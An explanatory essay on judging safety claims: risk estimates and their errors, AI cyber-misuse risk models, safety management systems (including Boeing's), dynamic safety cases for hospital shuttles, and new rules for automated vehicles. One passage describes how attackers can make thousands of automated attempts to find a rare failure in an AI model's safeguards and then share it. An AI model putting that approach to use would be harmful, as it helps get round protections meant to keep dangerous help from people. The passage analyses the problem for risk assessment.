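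Another defence is to give a range instead of a single figure, and to test how much the result changes when an assumption changes. This would have helped with the ammonia pipe, where changing the hours of use from 20 to 8,000 multiplies the estimate by 400. But one team's range can still be much too narrow. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise in which the teams' own error ranges were significantly narrower than the differences between the teams.

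Benjamin and colleagues would add a margin based on how wrong past estimates have been. If a new spacecraft must have a risk below 1 in 100 and the margin is a factor of 5, the analysis has to show a risk below 1 in 500. Their estimates of the right factor vary with how new and how rushed a design is. Total initial risk was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, developed under extreme time pressure, but about equal to it for the American Delta, which used parts proven on an earlier rocket. For nuclear reactors, the first full study predicted one core-melt accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three in about 15,000 years, four times the predicted rate. The margin is a sensible correction, but to set its size, someone has to judge whether a new system is more like Soyuz or Delta.

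Sometimes no correction is necessary. The societal risk criterion in the ASSURANCE study allowed an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year to affect 10 people. The teams' results ranged from 20 to 2,000, so they all agreed that the store exceeded the limit. (This was an easy case, because the organisers had invented an unusually dense population around the plant.)

Finally, defenders say the search for hazards is worth doing even if nobody trusts the risk estimates. All seven ASSURANCE teams found the most important accidents, despite using different methods. But finding a hazard does not ensure that anyone acts on it. NASA knew about the problem with the O-rings, and the Nimrod's hazard log had an entry for the fire that destroyed the aircraft. In both cases, people had judged the danger too small to need action.

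### AI misuse, where someone is looking for the weak point

Analysts of an ammonia store can look up how often pipes have broken. But a developer assessing a new AI model has no long record of severe harms from similar models, and the new model may be able to do things that earlier ones could not. Most of the developer's estimates are therefore like the ones a team had to guess for three causes of the truck accident.

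Misuse raises a further difficulty because attackers, unlike failing equipment, choose their targets and can keep trying. Suppose a safeguard fails at random in one of every 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model. An ordinary user will rarely see it fail, but someone who runs a program that makes 5,000 independent attempts has a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then tell others how. Attackers also move to new targets when defences improve, so last year's frequency of attacks may be a poor guide to next year's.

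*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) nevertheless sets out a way to calculate these risks. The modellers choose attack scenarios and estimate the risk of each without AI. They then estimate how each factor in the risk changes with an AI model's scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. Some estimates come from human experts and others from language models. The modellers connect the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, with a probability distribution for each, and sample from it repeatedly to get a range of possible results.

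The study's main result is the proportion by which AI increases expected harm. It also divides the increase among the risk factors and identifies which of the attackers' tactics gain most from AI. Its results include the uncertainty in the total risk, how much each factor contributes to that uncertainty, and how the human experts' uncertainty compares with that of the language models.

An invented example shows why the proportionate increase is easier to defend than the total. Suppose that 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs £1 million. The expected harm is £50 million. If AI raises the number of criminals to 120, the attempts to 12 and the success rate to 7 percent, the harm becomes

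$120 \times 12 \times 0.07 \times £1\text{ million} \approx £101\text{ million}$

Suppose each of the four figures could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about $3^{\sqrt{4}} = 9$ either way, so the harm could be between £11 million and £900 million. If the experts are too optimistic by a factor of three about all four figures, the total is off by a factor of $3^4 = 81$. The estimate that AI doubles the harm is less sensitive to such errors. For example, if there were 300 criminals at the start, AI would still double the harm, as long as it increased their number by the same proportion.

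A developer could therefore use such a risk model to argue that AI increases one kind of attack more than another, or to decide which safeguard to improve first. Showing that total harm stays below a fixed limit would be much harder. Even the doubling depends on the step from test scores to real attacks, which is the hardest part to check. Once an AI model solves nearly every task in a test, its score can barely rise even if its skill keeps improving.

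Agreement among the estimators would not show that their estimates are right either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites the Delphi technique, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the others' answers and then revise their own. This usually brings the estimates closer together, but a group can agree on a wrong figure. Language models may agree with human experts because they learned from the same publications.

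### Which claims the estimates can support, and how to test them

Risk estimates support modest conclusions best. A duty holder can reasonably claim that one precaution reduces a risk more than another, or that a risk is above or below a limit when every credible estimate, with a margin for past errors, falls on the same side. A claim to have reduced a risk as low as reasonably practicable is sound if every estimate in that range, including the margin, leads to the same decision. For a new system, an estimate of 1 in a million a year is too weak to support a claim that the system is safe. The figure reflects the analysts' beliefs, and a regulator should ask which assumptions produced it.

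A public record of forecasts and outcomes would show how far to trust the estimates. Suppose regulators collected forecasts for many plants, which together implied three accidents over the period of the record. The chance of seven or more accidents would be about 3 percent if the forecasts were right, but 79 percent if the true risks were three times as high. So a fairly small number of accidents could reveal an error of that size. But if the forecast risk were 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, the record would have to cover a total of 30,000 years of plant operation.

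Analysts can learn faster by also forecasting events that happen more often than accidents, such as eroded seals, leaks from small pipes, or successful attempts to get round an AI model's safeguards. They would have to publish each forecast before the results came in and keep the failed forecasts in the record. Accurate forecasts of eroded seals would have shown that NASA understood the erosion, but NASA would still have had to estimate how often an eroded seal destroys a Shuttle.

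## Does a good management system show that a particular system is safe?

An assessor who can't trust the estimated risk of a new product may judge the company behind it instead, reasoning that the product is probably safe if the company has a safety management system (SMS) and auditors have found competent people running it. Defenders of the management-system form think this is often the best evidence available, because products keep changing and the company controls the changes. Defenders of written arguments reply that a good SMS is a fact about the company, so the assessor needs a further reason to conclude that this particular product is safe.

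The reason would have to show that well-managed organisations make safer products, that auditors can tell which organisations are well managed, and that this product went through the system the auditors saw. An invented example shows how much depends on the audit. Half the firms that make pool drains are well managed, and 2 percent of their drains are dangerous, compared with 10 percent at the other firms. A buyer who knows nothing about a firm faces a 6 percent chance of getting a dangerous drain. A perfect audit would reduce this to 2 percent for the firms that pass. But if auditors pass 90 percent of the well-managed firms and 40 percent of the others, the chance for a firm that passes is

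$(0.45 \times 0.02 + 0.20 \times 0.10)/0.65 \approx 4.5\%$

The buyer would learn more from an engineer who spent an afternoon measuring how hard the drain pulls.

### Do management systems reduce accidents?

Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, searched eight databases for studies of management systems meant to protect workers. They found 23 relevant articles, of which 13 were good enough to use and only one was high quality. The results were generally positive, with some null findings and no negative ones. According to a summary by the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination in York, one study reported a 13 percent fall in the cost per employee of compensating injured workers, and two others reported falls of 25 and 52 percent in insurance premiums. Robson and colleagues still thought the evidence was insufficient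 to recommend for or against any of the systems.

Their caution seems right. Some of the positive results showed only that staff reported more hazards, or that the company had put more of the system in place. The one high-quality study, a randomised trial, reported no injury data. Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems*, also warned that the results for voluntary systems might look consistently good because researchers publish successes more readily than failures.

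Thomas (2012), in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, examined the question for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. He kept 37 of 2,009 articles, none of them about railways. Of the 37, 23 concerned injuries to workers and 14 concerned rare catastrophes, such as a plane crash or an explosion at a chemical works.

Nineteen of the 37 studies used objective measures. Fifteen of those dealt with workers' safety, and most found that some part of an SMS helped, but the parts that helped differed between studies. In a study of Thai construction, they were accident investigation, audits, control of subcontractors and safety incentives. In a study of American manufacturers, they were finding hazards, tracking the work to control them, and health promotion. The other 18 studies relied on surveys in which people rated both their company's SMS and its safety.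 Cheerful respondents may rate both highly, which creates a correlation even if neither affects the other.

Only four studies used objective data from industries where catastrophes are the main concern. In one, scores from a standard audit of European sites did not predict injuries or escapes of dangerous substances. In another, from the United States, there was no real relationship between everyday safety and catastrophes. In a more encouraging study of the UK offshore industry, accident rates were lower where managers were committed to safety and companies looked after workers' health.

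Thomas writes in his opening summary that an SMS appears to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but in his discussion he writes that even the latest research can't adequately answer whether it does. His evidence fits the discussion better. He points out that some measures hardly need a trial, and that nobody has run one for parachutes. Investigating accidents may be another such measure, because a company can't remove a cause it doesn't know about. But an SMS has many parts (Australian railway rules list 29), and Thomas warns that each added part may take time away from the parts that matter.

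He also quotes a 2006 review that found accidents had fallen less than expected after companies adopted these systems. Most practitioners responded that the companies had not adopted "effective" ones. They may be right, but if only a fall in accidents can show that a system is effective, no result could count against the claim that effective systems reduce accidents.

Better data have appeared since. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for systems that protect workers, by combining certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury figures. Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. To separate this from any effect of certification itself, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how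 injuries changed in the two groups. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 percent.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found that safety improved at 211 US manufacturers after certification. The improvement was larger where operations were complex and a problem in one part quickly affected others. But Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, compared Korean workplaces certified under the newer standard with matched uncertified ones and found no significant difference in injuries and deaths. They used a survey from a single year, so they could not tell whether the certified workplaces had improved. A broader review, *Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions*, reports that some studies found a benefit and others found no clear effect.

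The 20 percent figure is the relevant one for a legislator deciding whether to require an SMS, because the legislator needs to know what effect an SMS has. An assessor judging one workplace can also take into account that safer workplaces tend to apply for certification, which makes a certificate informative even where certification changed nothing. However, these later studies measured harm to a company's own workers, and a factory where nobody gets hurt can still make a dangerous aeroplane.

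### Five stars and a disaster

South African companies could earn up to five stars for safety from an organisation called NOSA. Its auditors scored about 300 items, down to how high workers stacked goods. For five stars, a company needed a score of at least 91 percent and a low rate of disabling injuries.

*The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety* (Hedlund, 2014) compared these ratings with serious injuries from 1997 to 1999. Companies in the scheme had fewer fatal and permanently disabling injuries than manufacturing as a whole, and those with more stars tended to have fewer still. The rating method partly explains the second result, because a low injury rate helped companies earn stars. Hedlund suspects that some unsafe companies stopped or paused their audits after too many injuries, and he found some evidence that companies with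 poor attitudes to safety had deceived the auditors.

He considers the stars a sound but imperfect guide. He also quotes a public inquiry that was much harsher about similar ratings in South African mines. Very large disasters had continued at mines with many stars, and the inquiry found no basis for encouraging such systems. Both judgements could be right if auditors are better at recognising the conditions that prevent crushed hands than those that prevent an underground disaster.

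### Boeing's management system on paper and in the factory

Boeing expanded its SMS across the company after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, allows certain Boeing employees to approve designs and aircraft on its behalf. In 2020 Congress ordered an expert panel to examine how companies with this power manage safety. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Its final report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024), contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

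| Part of the SMS | What Boeing had | What the panel found |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Manuals that followed the international and FAA frameworks | Many employees did not know the purpose of the SMS, and constant changes to the documents confused them |
| Training | Courses for all employees, with counts of who had completed them | Boeing did not measure whether anyone had become competent |
| Reporting | A channel called Speak Up | Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, whose reports did not always reach the SMS |
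| Indicators | A dashboard of safety measures | Employees and some managers knew little about it |

Managers who decided employees' pay could also investigate safety reports from their own part of the company, which made some employees hesitant to report. Product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the executives' annual bonus for 2022. The panel praised some of what it found, including a programme in which groups of employees learned about the SMS and taught their colleagues. But Boeing supplied none of the data the panel requested on whether its reforms had helped the employees who act for the FAA to make sound decisions.

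An auditor who compared the manuals with the international framework would have been satisfied. The panel learned more by interviewing employees. But Congress had not asked it to investigate particular accidents, and the panel did not try to show that any one aeroplane was unsafe.

On 5 January 2024, about seven weeks before the report appeared, a door plug filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed through 14,830 feet. The bolts that should have held the plug were missing. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* attributes the blowout to Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, also concluded that over the previous two years Boeing's voluntary SMS had been inadequate, had lacked formal FAA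 oversight and had not actively looked for risks. Investigators may judge an organisation more severely because they know how the accident happened. The panel that wrote the report, however, had begun its work ten months before the blowout, and it found similar weaknesses.

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and said in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it was tracking each one. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends another independent review of Boeing's safety culture, with the results used to improve the SMS.

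The FAA's next important decision relied mainly on evidence about aircraft. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aeroplane is safe to operate. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some of these aeroplanes. FAA (2026) reports that over eight months the findings about production quality were comparable whoever issued the certificates. In July 2026 the FAA therefore let Boeing issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aeroplanes, and said it would keep assessing the company's SMS and safety culture.

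Alternating the weeks was a sensible test, because both groups of aeroplanes came from the same factories in the same months. It could have shown that Boeing's staff were passing work the FAA would have rejected, but it couldn't have revealed faults that both missed. It was also a weak test for rare faults. If one aeroplane in 500 had a serious defect, there would be a 67 percent chance that a group of 200 contained none. The FAA's announcement doesn't give the number of aeroplanes or findings.

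### The hundredth update

The hospital's shuttles get new software every month. By the hundredth update, a little over eight years after the service opens, the argument about version 4.2 will be about software that no shuttle has run for years. This is the best point in favour of the management-system form, and it applies to anything that changes after approval.

If each update has a 1 percent chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the chance that at least one of 100 updates introduces one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. If the developer catches nine out of ten such faults before release, the chance falls to about 10 percent, but a better argument about version 4.2 would not change either figure.

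An SMS deals with this first through *change control*. Before anyone alters the system, somebody records what will change, works out what else it could affect, and chooses tests that could reveal a problem. Someone with the authority to refuse the change then decides whether to go ahead. The developer keeps the old version in case it has to withdraw the new one.

Change control can fail because people don't treat something as a change. When factory workers remove a part from an aeroplane and refit it, they alter something that inspectors may already have checked. Even an excellent review process will miss this if nobody tells the reviewers that the part was removed. The NTSB found that the FAA had not made Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" problems with how it removed parts.

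*Incident reporting* is meant to catch what change control misses. Each report is valuable, but the number of reports is hard to interpret. If a pool's staff report ten near misses this year and reported two last year, the pool may have become more dangerous, or the manager may have stopped scolding people who report things. Hedlund describes the opposite problem in highly rated South African mines, where recorded injuries declined while deaths, which are harder to hide, continued at about the same rate. The critics he cites thought the mines were more likely to be under-reporting injuries than to have become safer.

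A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement that an organisation tracks because a change in it should warn of harm. It needs a threshold and a person who has to act when the measurement crosses that threshold, as with the alarm for the shuttles' hard stops. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Boeing could easily count the employees who had completed a course, but the count did not show whether they could do the work. If the American study in Thomas's review is right, everyday injuries may be no better as a warning of catastrophe, so an airline would learn little about its chance of a crash from a low number of sprained ankles among its baggage handlers.

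So the organisation needs a reason to think each indicator is connected with a particular kind of accident. Toulmin calls such a reason a warrant, and defenders of written arguments say it belongs in the assurance case.

### Tying the indicators to claims

For systems that change, they propose a *dynamic safety case*. The developer attaches a measurement to each claim that could stop being true and decides in advance what result would require the claim to be reviewed.

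On the shuttles' loop, one claim is that a shuttle passing a parked ambulance at 10 km/h will stop short of anyone who walks out at least 3 metres ahead. For a speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the longest delay before braking that still allows this is

$t = (3 - v^2/2a)/v \approx 0.73$ seconds

on a dry road. The expected delay is half a second, so there is a little to spare. The hospital could put a fixed camera beside the ambulance bay to measure the real delay whenever a shuttle brakes for somebody.

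| Claim | What the hospital measures | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A shuttle brakes soon enough after a person comes into view | Delay recorded by the fixed camera | Any delay over 0.7 seconds |
| Shuttles slow to 10 km/h beside parked vehicles that hide the roadside | Speed as each shuttle passes the bay | Any such pass at a clearly higher speed |
| The argument covers every kind of dangerous encounter on the loop | Near misses reported by staff and passengers | One near miss that fits no branch of the argument |

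The fixed camera might show the one-second delay that the supplier's new image sensor caused at dusk, which the count of hard stops would probably not show. Each shuttle passes the bay about 34 times a day, three or four of them at dusk. If the altered shuttle has to brake for a person in dark clothing on one dusk pass in ten, the hospital gets a useful measurement of it about every three days.

A delay of 1 second contradicts the claim about braking. The claim about pedestrians beside the ambulance loses its support, and so does the top claim that the shuttles are safe enough. Software can mark every claim that depended on the failed one, so the engineers know which parts of the argument to reconsider. While the shuttle is off the evening service, they may replace the sensor, slow the shuttle at dusk, or limit the claim to daylight.

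The measuring camera has to be separate from the shuttle because the shuttle's own log begins only when its software detects the person. In that log, a late detection followed by prompt braking would look like good performance. Anyone choosing an indicator has to check whether the fault it should reveal could also corrupt the measurement.

A written argument also makes it harder to ignore an inconvenient alarm. A manager under pressure could raise the threshold to 1.1 seconds, but she would have to explain how a shuttle that needs 4 metres to stop can stop in 3. She could raise the threshold for the count of hard stops without contradicting anything written down.

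This reply answers much of the complaint that an approved case goes out of date, but an assessor still has to consider the organisation. Somebody has to keep the camera clean, read the alerts and have the power to stop a shuttle. If the staff know as little about their alerts as Boeing's employees knew about their dashboard, the case won't be dynamic in practice. The developer also has to think of a claim before anyone can monitor it. The last row of the table offers some protection, but only if people recognise a near miss and report it.

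Published work on dynamic safety cases is mainly proposals and demonstrations, and there seems to be no study comparing accidents with and without them. The FAA's alternating weeks at Boeing used part of the idea, since a decision depended on measurements relevant to a particular claim. But the FAA did not publish a full argument or say what result would have made it refuse. It was also deciding only whether to return a power to Boeing, which is simpler than keeping a whole case current.

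### When evidence about the organisation counts

Evidence about an organisation supports a claim about a product best when it concerns the work that makes the claim true. For example, the log of morning checks on the pool's drain covers supports the council's claim that the drain is safe, especially if an inspector has found the log accurate on surprise visits. A certificate for the council's whole SMS supports that claim only weakly, because the auditors may never have visited this pool. An audit is also useful evidence only if a bad organisation would probably fail it. The panel's interviews at Boeing met this condition much better than a comparison of manuals would have.

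An organisation's record with earlier products is useful evidence when a new product resembles them. A firm that has made safe drains for thirty years has shown that its methods work for drains. If it starts making driverless shuttles, its staff may follow the same careful procedures without knowing which dangers to look for, so the assessor needs much more evidence about the shuttle itself.

Claims about the future require evidence about the organisation, because nobody can test software that hasn't been written yet. An assessor can only ask whether the people who write it will find its faults before release, and whether the people who run it will notice the faults that remain.

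A planted-fault test could help to answer this. An independent team would put faults into trial updates, without telling the reviewers which updates contained them, and count how many the reviewers caught. If the reviewers caught all 30 planted faults, an assessor could be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 90 percent of similar faults. The test would be more informative than a certificate of training, though its result would depend on how closely the planted faults resembled real ones.

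To find out whether good management makes products safer in general, regulators would have to rate many manufacturers' SMSs and then count the serious defects in their products. If highly rated manufacturers had half as many defects as poorly rated ones for the same output, a total of about 75 defects would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Regulators would have to record the ratings before the defects came to light, and keep counting defects at manufacturers that dropped out of the audits, because some of those may be the least safe.

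## Self-driving vehicles: rules that ask for all three

New international rules for self-driving vehicles require evidence about the company as well as the product. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body for vehicle standards, adopted two instruments on automated driving systems. Both require the manufacturer to have a safety management system (SMS) and to write a safety case for the vehicle that addresses the risks that remain.

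According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the instruments cover systems that can do all the driving within a stated operating context. This includes a car whose driver can look away on the motorway but must take over at the exit. Adaptive cruise control is not covered.

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 share a technical foundation but differ in legal effect. The Regulation is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The GTR is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, a country that decides it can't incorporate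 a GTR must explain why in writing.

UN News (2026) reported that the new rules would enter into force in roughly a month, but Regulation No. 185 will take longer. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, so the Regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will not take effect if more than one-fifth of them object.

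### What a manufacturer has to supply

Traditional vehicle rules set tests, such as stopping within a certain distance from a certain speed, but the new instruments mostly don't. The Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on the SMS, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The January draft of the GTR, quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but attached no number to that requirement.

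The table lists the four main things a manufacturer must supply. The last column applies to countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale.

| Requirement | Form it belongs to | What the authority judges | What follows if it is inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audited SMS for the vehicle's whole life, from development to use | Management system | Whether the company can manage safety as the vehicle and its use change | The authority should refuse approval |
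| A safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence | Argument, with the results of risk management inside it | Whether the evidence shows that this system is free from unreasonable risk | The authority should refuse approval until the manufacturer repairs the case |
| Credible simulation, track tests and road tests | Evidence for the argument | Whether the tests are a good guide to real driving | The authority may demand demonstrations or more tests |
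| Monitoring and reporting in service | Management system, and a check on the argument | Whether the manufacturer notices, investigates and reports problems | The manufacturer has to correct the problem; when the authority must reconsider its approval is less clear |

The requirement for credible tests matters most for simulation. Suppose the developer of the hospital's shuttles simulates 100,000 people stepping out from behind an ambulance, some of them in wheelchairs. If the programmers assumed that the sensors always detect a wheelchair at 30 metres, the simulated shuttles will stop for wheelchairs in every run, whether or not real shuttles would. The authority therefore has to ask how the developer checked the simulator. The developer could, for example, simulate the 300 track trials and compare the predicted stopping distances with the measured ones.

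### How the parts depend on each other

An assessor who reads that the shuttle stopped in all 300 trials probably didn't see them, and needs some reason to believe that the engineers tested the right software and reported every trial, including any that went badly. A good SMS provides that reason, because it controls software versions, keeps records and has outsiders audit them. But it can't make up for a poor choice of test, such as using only a dummy of a standing adult. The safety case exposes the missing wheelchair trials, because somebody has to explain there why the results apply to everyone on the loop.

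Data from service test both the safety claims and the process behind them. If a shuttle hits a wheelchair user, the collision casts doubt on the claim that the shuttle stops for people and on the process that let the developer release it without wheelchair trials.

Monitoring by the manufacturer has a further advantage over monitoring by one operator. The hospital would need about 14 years to cover the 7 million injury-free kilometres that would support its claim. If the developer sold 1,000 shuttles that drove as much as the hospital's, they would cover 50 million km a year and reach 7 million in about seven weeks. At the average British rate, they would injure about 21 people a year. If they were twice as dangerous, the developer would expect about 42 injuries, which is easy to distinguish from 21. (With monthly updates, though, each version would drive only about 4 million km before the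 next one replaced it.)

A proposed addition to the guidance on the rules directly links service data to the safety case. When an automated vehicle can't continue, it should bring itself to a safer state, for example by stopping on the hard shoulder. Under the proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, failures to do this include responding differently from how the manufacturer's safety case described. If a shuttle was supposed to pull into a lay-by but stopped in front of the emergency entrance, that might count as a failure even if nobody hit it.

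### Where the risk assessment goes

Risk management is part of both the SMS and the safety case. The SMS must include a process for finding and assessing hazards, and the safety case must use the results. According to Sidley, the January draft requires the case to show that the manufacturer has identified and mitigated the hazards, and that the residual risk is below the level of "unreasonable risk". The manufacturer then revisits its list of hazards in response to reports from vehicles in service.

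The entry about pedestrians in the hospital's hazard log put the residual risk at 0.01 deaths a year for the fleet. In a safety case, the developer must also argue that this estimate is sound and that a risk of that size is reasonable.

The instruments require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. This standard can give a different answer from the British ALARP test. Average traffic would cause about 0.0015 deaths a year over the distance the ten shuttles drive. On the log's estimate, the shuttles are nearly seven times as dangerous, so they should fail the UN comparison. The £300,000 radar would halve the risk, but they would still fail. Under ALARP, a hospital that used a disproportion factor of 2 could run the same shuttles without the radar. However, a much safer shuttle could pass the UN comparison while ALARP still required a cheap precaution, such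 as moving the ambulance bay.

### The EU's 2022 regulation

The EU already had similar rules, but only for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve these vehicles' driving systems. Like the UN instruments, it combines an SMS with a safety concept for the vehicle, validation and reporting from use. The UN instruments extended this approach to cars that sometimes hand control back to a driver. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to bring Regulation No. 185 into its own approval system soon after adoption.

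In both, an official has to be satisfied before the vehicle reaches the public, so the official's skill matters. Under Regulation No. 185 it matters beyond one country, because other countries accept the approval. Switzerland asked the working party whether the draft's provisions on the competencies of approval authorities applied to authorities that only receive an approval. The British representative replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it. A French or Japanese regulator may therefore have to accept a judgement about a safety case that it would have made differently.

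### When manufacturers certify their own vehicles

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards and attach a certification label. No official approves a vehicle before it is sold, but NHTSA tests vehicles and investigates defects afterwards. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) contrasts this with type approval, in which most of the scrutiny falls on documents and tests before sale.

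The difference matters a great deal for a safety case. A manufacturer can easily certify for itself that a car stops within a set distance, because anyone can repeat the test and get the same answer. If it certifies for itself that a risk is reasonable, it is judging its own argument, and the first outsider to read the case critically may be investigating a crash. Sidley notes that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, so "free from unreasonable risk" would fit badly. The firm thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the GTR into its regulations.

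The US federal government had no safety rule specifically for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA does require incident reports, and in 2026 it sought approval to continue this for three years with a shorter list of requirements. So the United States has a mandatory version of the last row of the table, while the other rows depend mainly on guidance and companies' choices.

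On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a docket, a public file for comments, on new voluntary guidance. The agency plans to release drafts one chapter at a time and combine them later. A summary by GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including "Safety Management System", "Safety Case" and chapters on testing, data monitoring and driverless deployment. The comment period ends on 31 July 2027 unless NHTSA extends it.

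Separate chapters will be easier to write and update, but a company could follow the management chapter and treat the safety case chapter as optional. NHTSA could prevent this by explaining in the safety case chapter which evidence should come from the SMS and what the SMS can't establish.

A bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), would give NHTSA clearer and broader powers over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. The bill had not become law when Sidley described it in March.

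### Draft guidance on the UN rules

Officials and industry representatives have been drafting a guidance and interpretation document for the two UN instruments. It covers how to structure a safety case, define the operating context, judge whether a simulation is credible, carry out confirmatory tests and report incidents. In July 2026 they worked through nearly 60 requests for changes at a meeting in Brussels. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the World Forum is due to discuss the document in November 2026, and it could be adopted in March 2027.

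The guidance adds no requirements. Wording proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that its examples are optional and that manufacturers must tailor each safety case to the system, its features and its operating context. Authorities would assess each case on its own merits. This discourages manufacturers from filling in a template, but two authorities could reasonably ask for quite different things.

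Some of the proposed edits concern when existing reasoning still applies. One passage referred to "no new behaviours or traffic flows". In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed adding traffic density and types of moving road user. Suppose the shuttles' developer wants to reuse its case at a second hospital, where the roads are the same but many patients ride mobility scooters. The longer wording would make the scooters harder to overlook.

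Two other proposals would weaken the guidance on the SMS. One would delete the expectation that a company actively develops and maintains competence through structured training, and would focus instead on whether the company has and maintains training plans. The other would change a sentence about "effective communication channels" to one about the existence of channels. The second was meant to streamline the text, and an auditor can check existence more consistently than effectiveness. But Boeing had courses and a reporting channel, and the expert panel found fault with both. An SMS that passed under this weaker guidance would give an assessor less reason to trust the evidence in the safety case.

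### Amendments under discussion in autumn 2026

Work on changing the instruments began before Regulation No. 185 had taken effect. A new group is due to deliver proposals by January 2029, and officials discussed a first batch in Sydney in October 2026. The European Commission's candidates, as GlobalAutoRegs lists them, include:

- a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet;
- common rules for SMS audits, and recognition of SMS certificates between countries;
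- a division of responsibility between the manufacturer and the operator;
- clearer, measurable definitions of the incidents that manufacturers must report;
- indicators that give warning before a crash;
- an explicit route from findings in service to corrective action and a review of the approval.

The last item would fill the gap in the fourth row of the table. The item on operators matters for the shuttles because the developer controls the software and the hospital controls the workshop that fitted the new camera. Changes to parts will go unmonitored if each assumes that the other is monitoring them.

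The Commission also presented research on warning indicators, using American data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That is a good score for research, but because normal driving is far more common than crashing, most alarms based on this distance could still be false.

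Britain submitted a list of drafting faults, including a self-contradictory definition of "critical occurrence". In a second paper, it pointed out requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. When a requirement has no assessment provision, the manufacturer has a duty but the assessor doesn't know how to check that it has been met.

Japan raised the problem of *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Such a system can be more flexible, but engineers have trouble seeing why it makes a given decision. The argument about the ambulance relied on a shuttle detecting a person and then braking half a second later. An end-to-end system may have no separate moment of detection to measure, so the developer would have to argue from the behaviour of the whole vehicle,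 with many more tests and perhaps a fixed camera like the one beside the ambulance bay.

The Netherlands proposed a further management system just for AI, covering training data, development, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the proposal would avoid the need for product-specific AI tests and for new approvals when a manufacturer updates its model. This would help a company that releases software every month. It would also mean trusting the company's process instead of new evidence about each model, and the accident research on management systems does not justify that much trust.

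### What the assessor still has to decide

No agreed number defines "unreasonable", and even the comparison with a competent and careful driver leaves much undecided. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records guidance proposed by Britain, under which the manufacturer would explain how it applies the comparison and accounts for national differences. The manufacturer could start from a reference driver or from behaviour.

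The choice can decide the result. Suppose a human takes a full second to start braking, as the shuttle with the cheaper camera does at dusk. If the reference driver passes the ambulance at the shuttle's speed of 10 km/h, both need 3.7 metres to stop. Both would hit someone who walked out 3 metres ahead, so the shuttle is as good as the human. But if the manufacturer observes careful drivers and finds that they slow to 8 km/h beside a parked ambulance, those drivers would stop in 2.8 metres and avoid the person, so the shuttle is worse.

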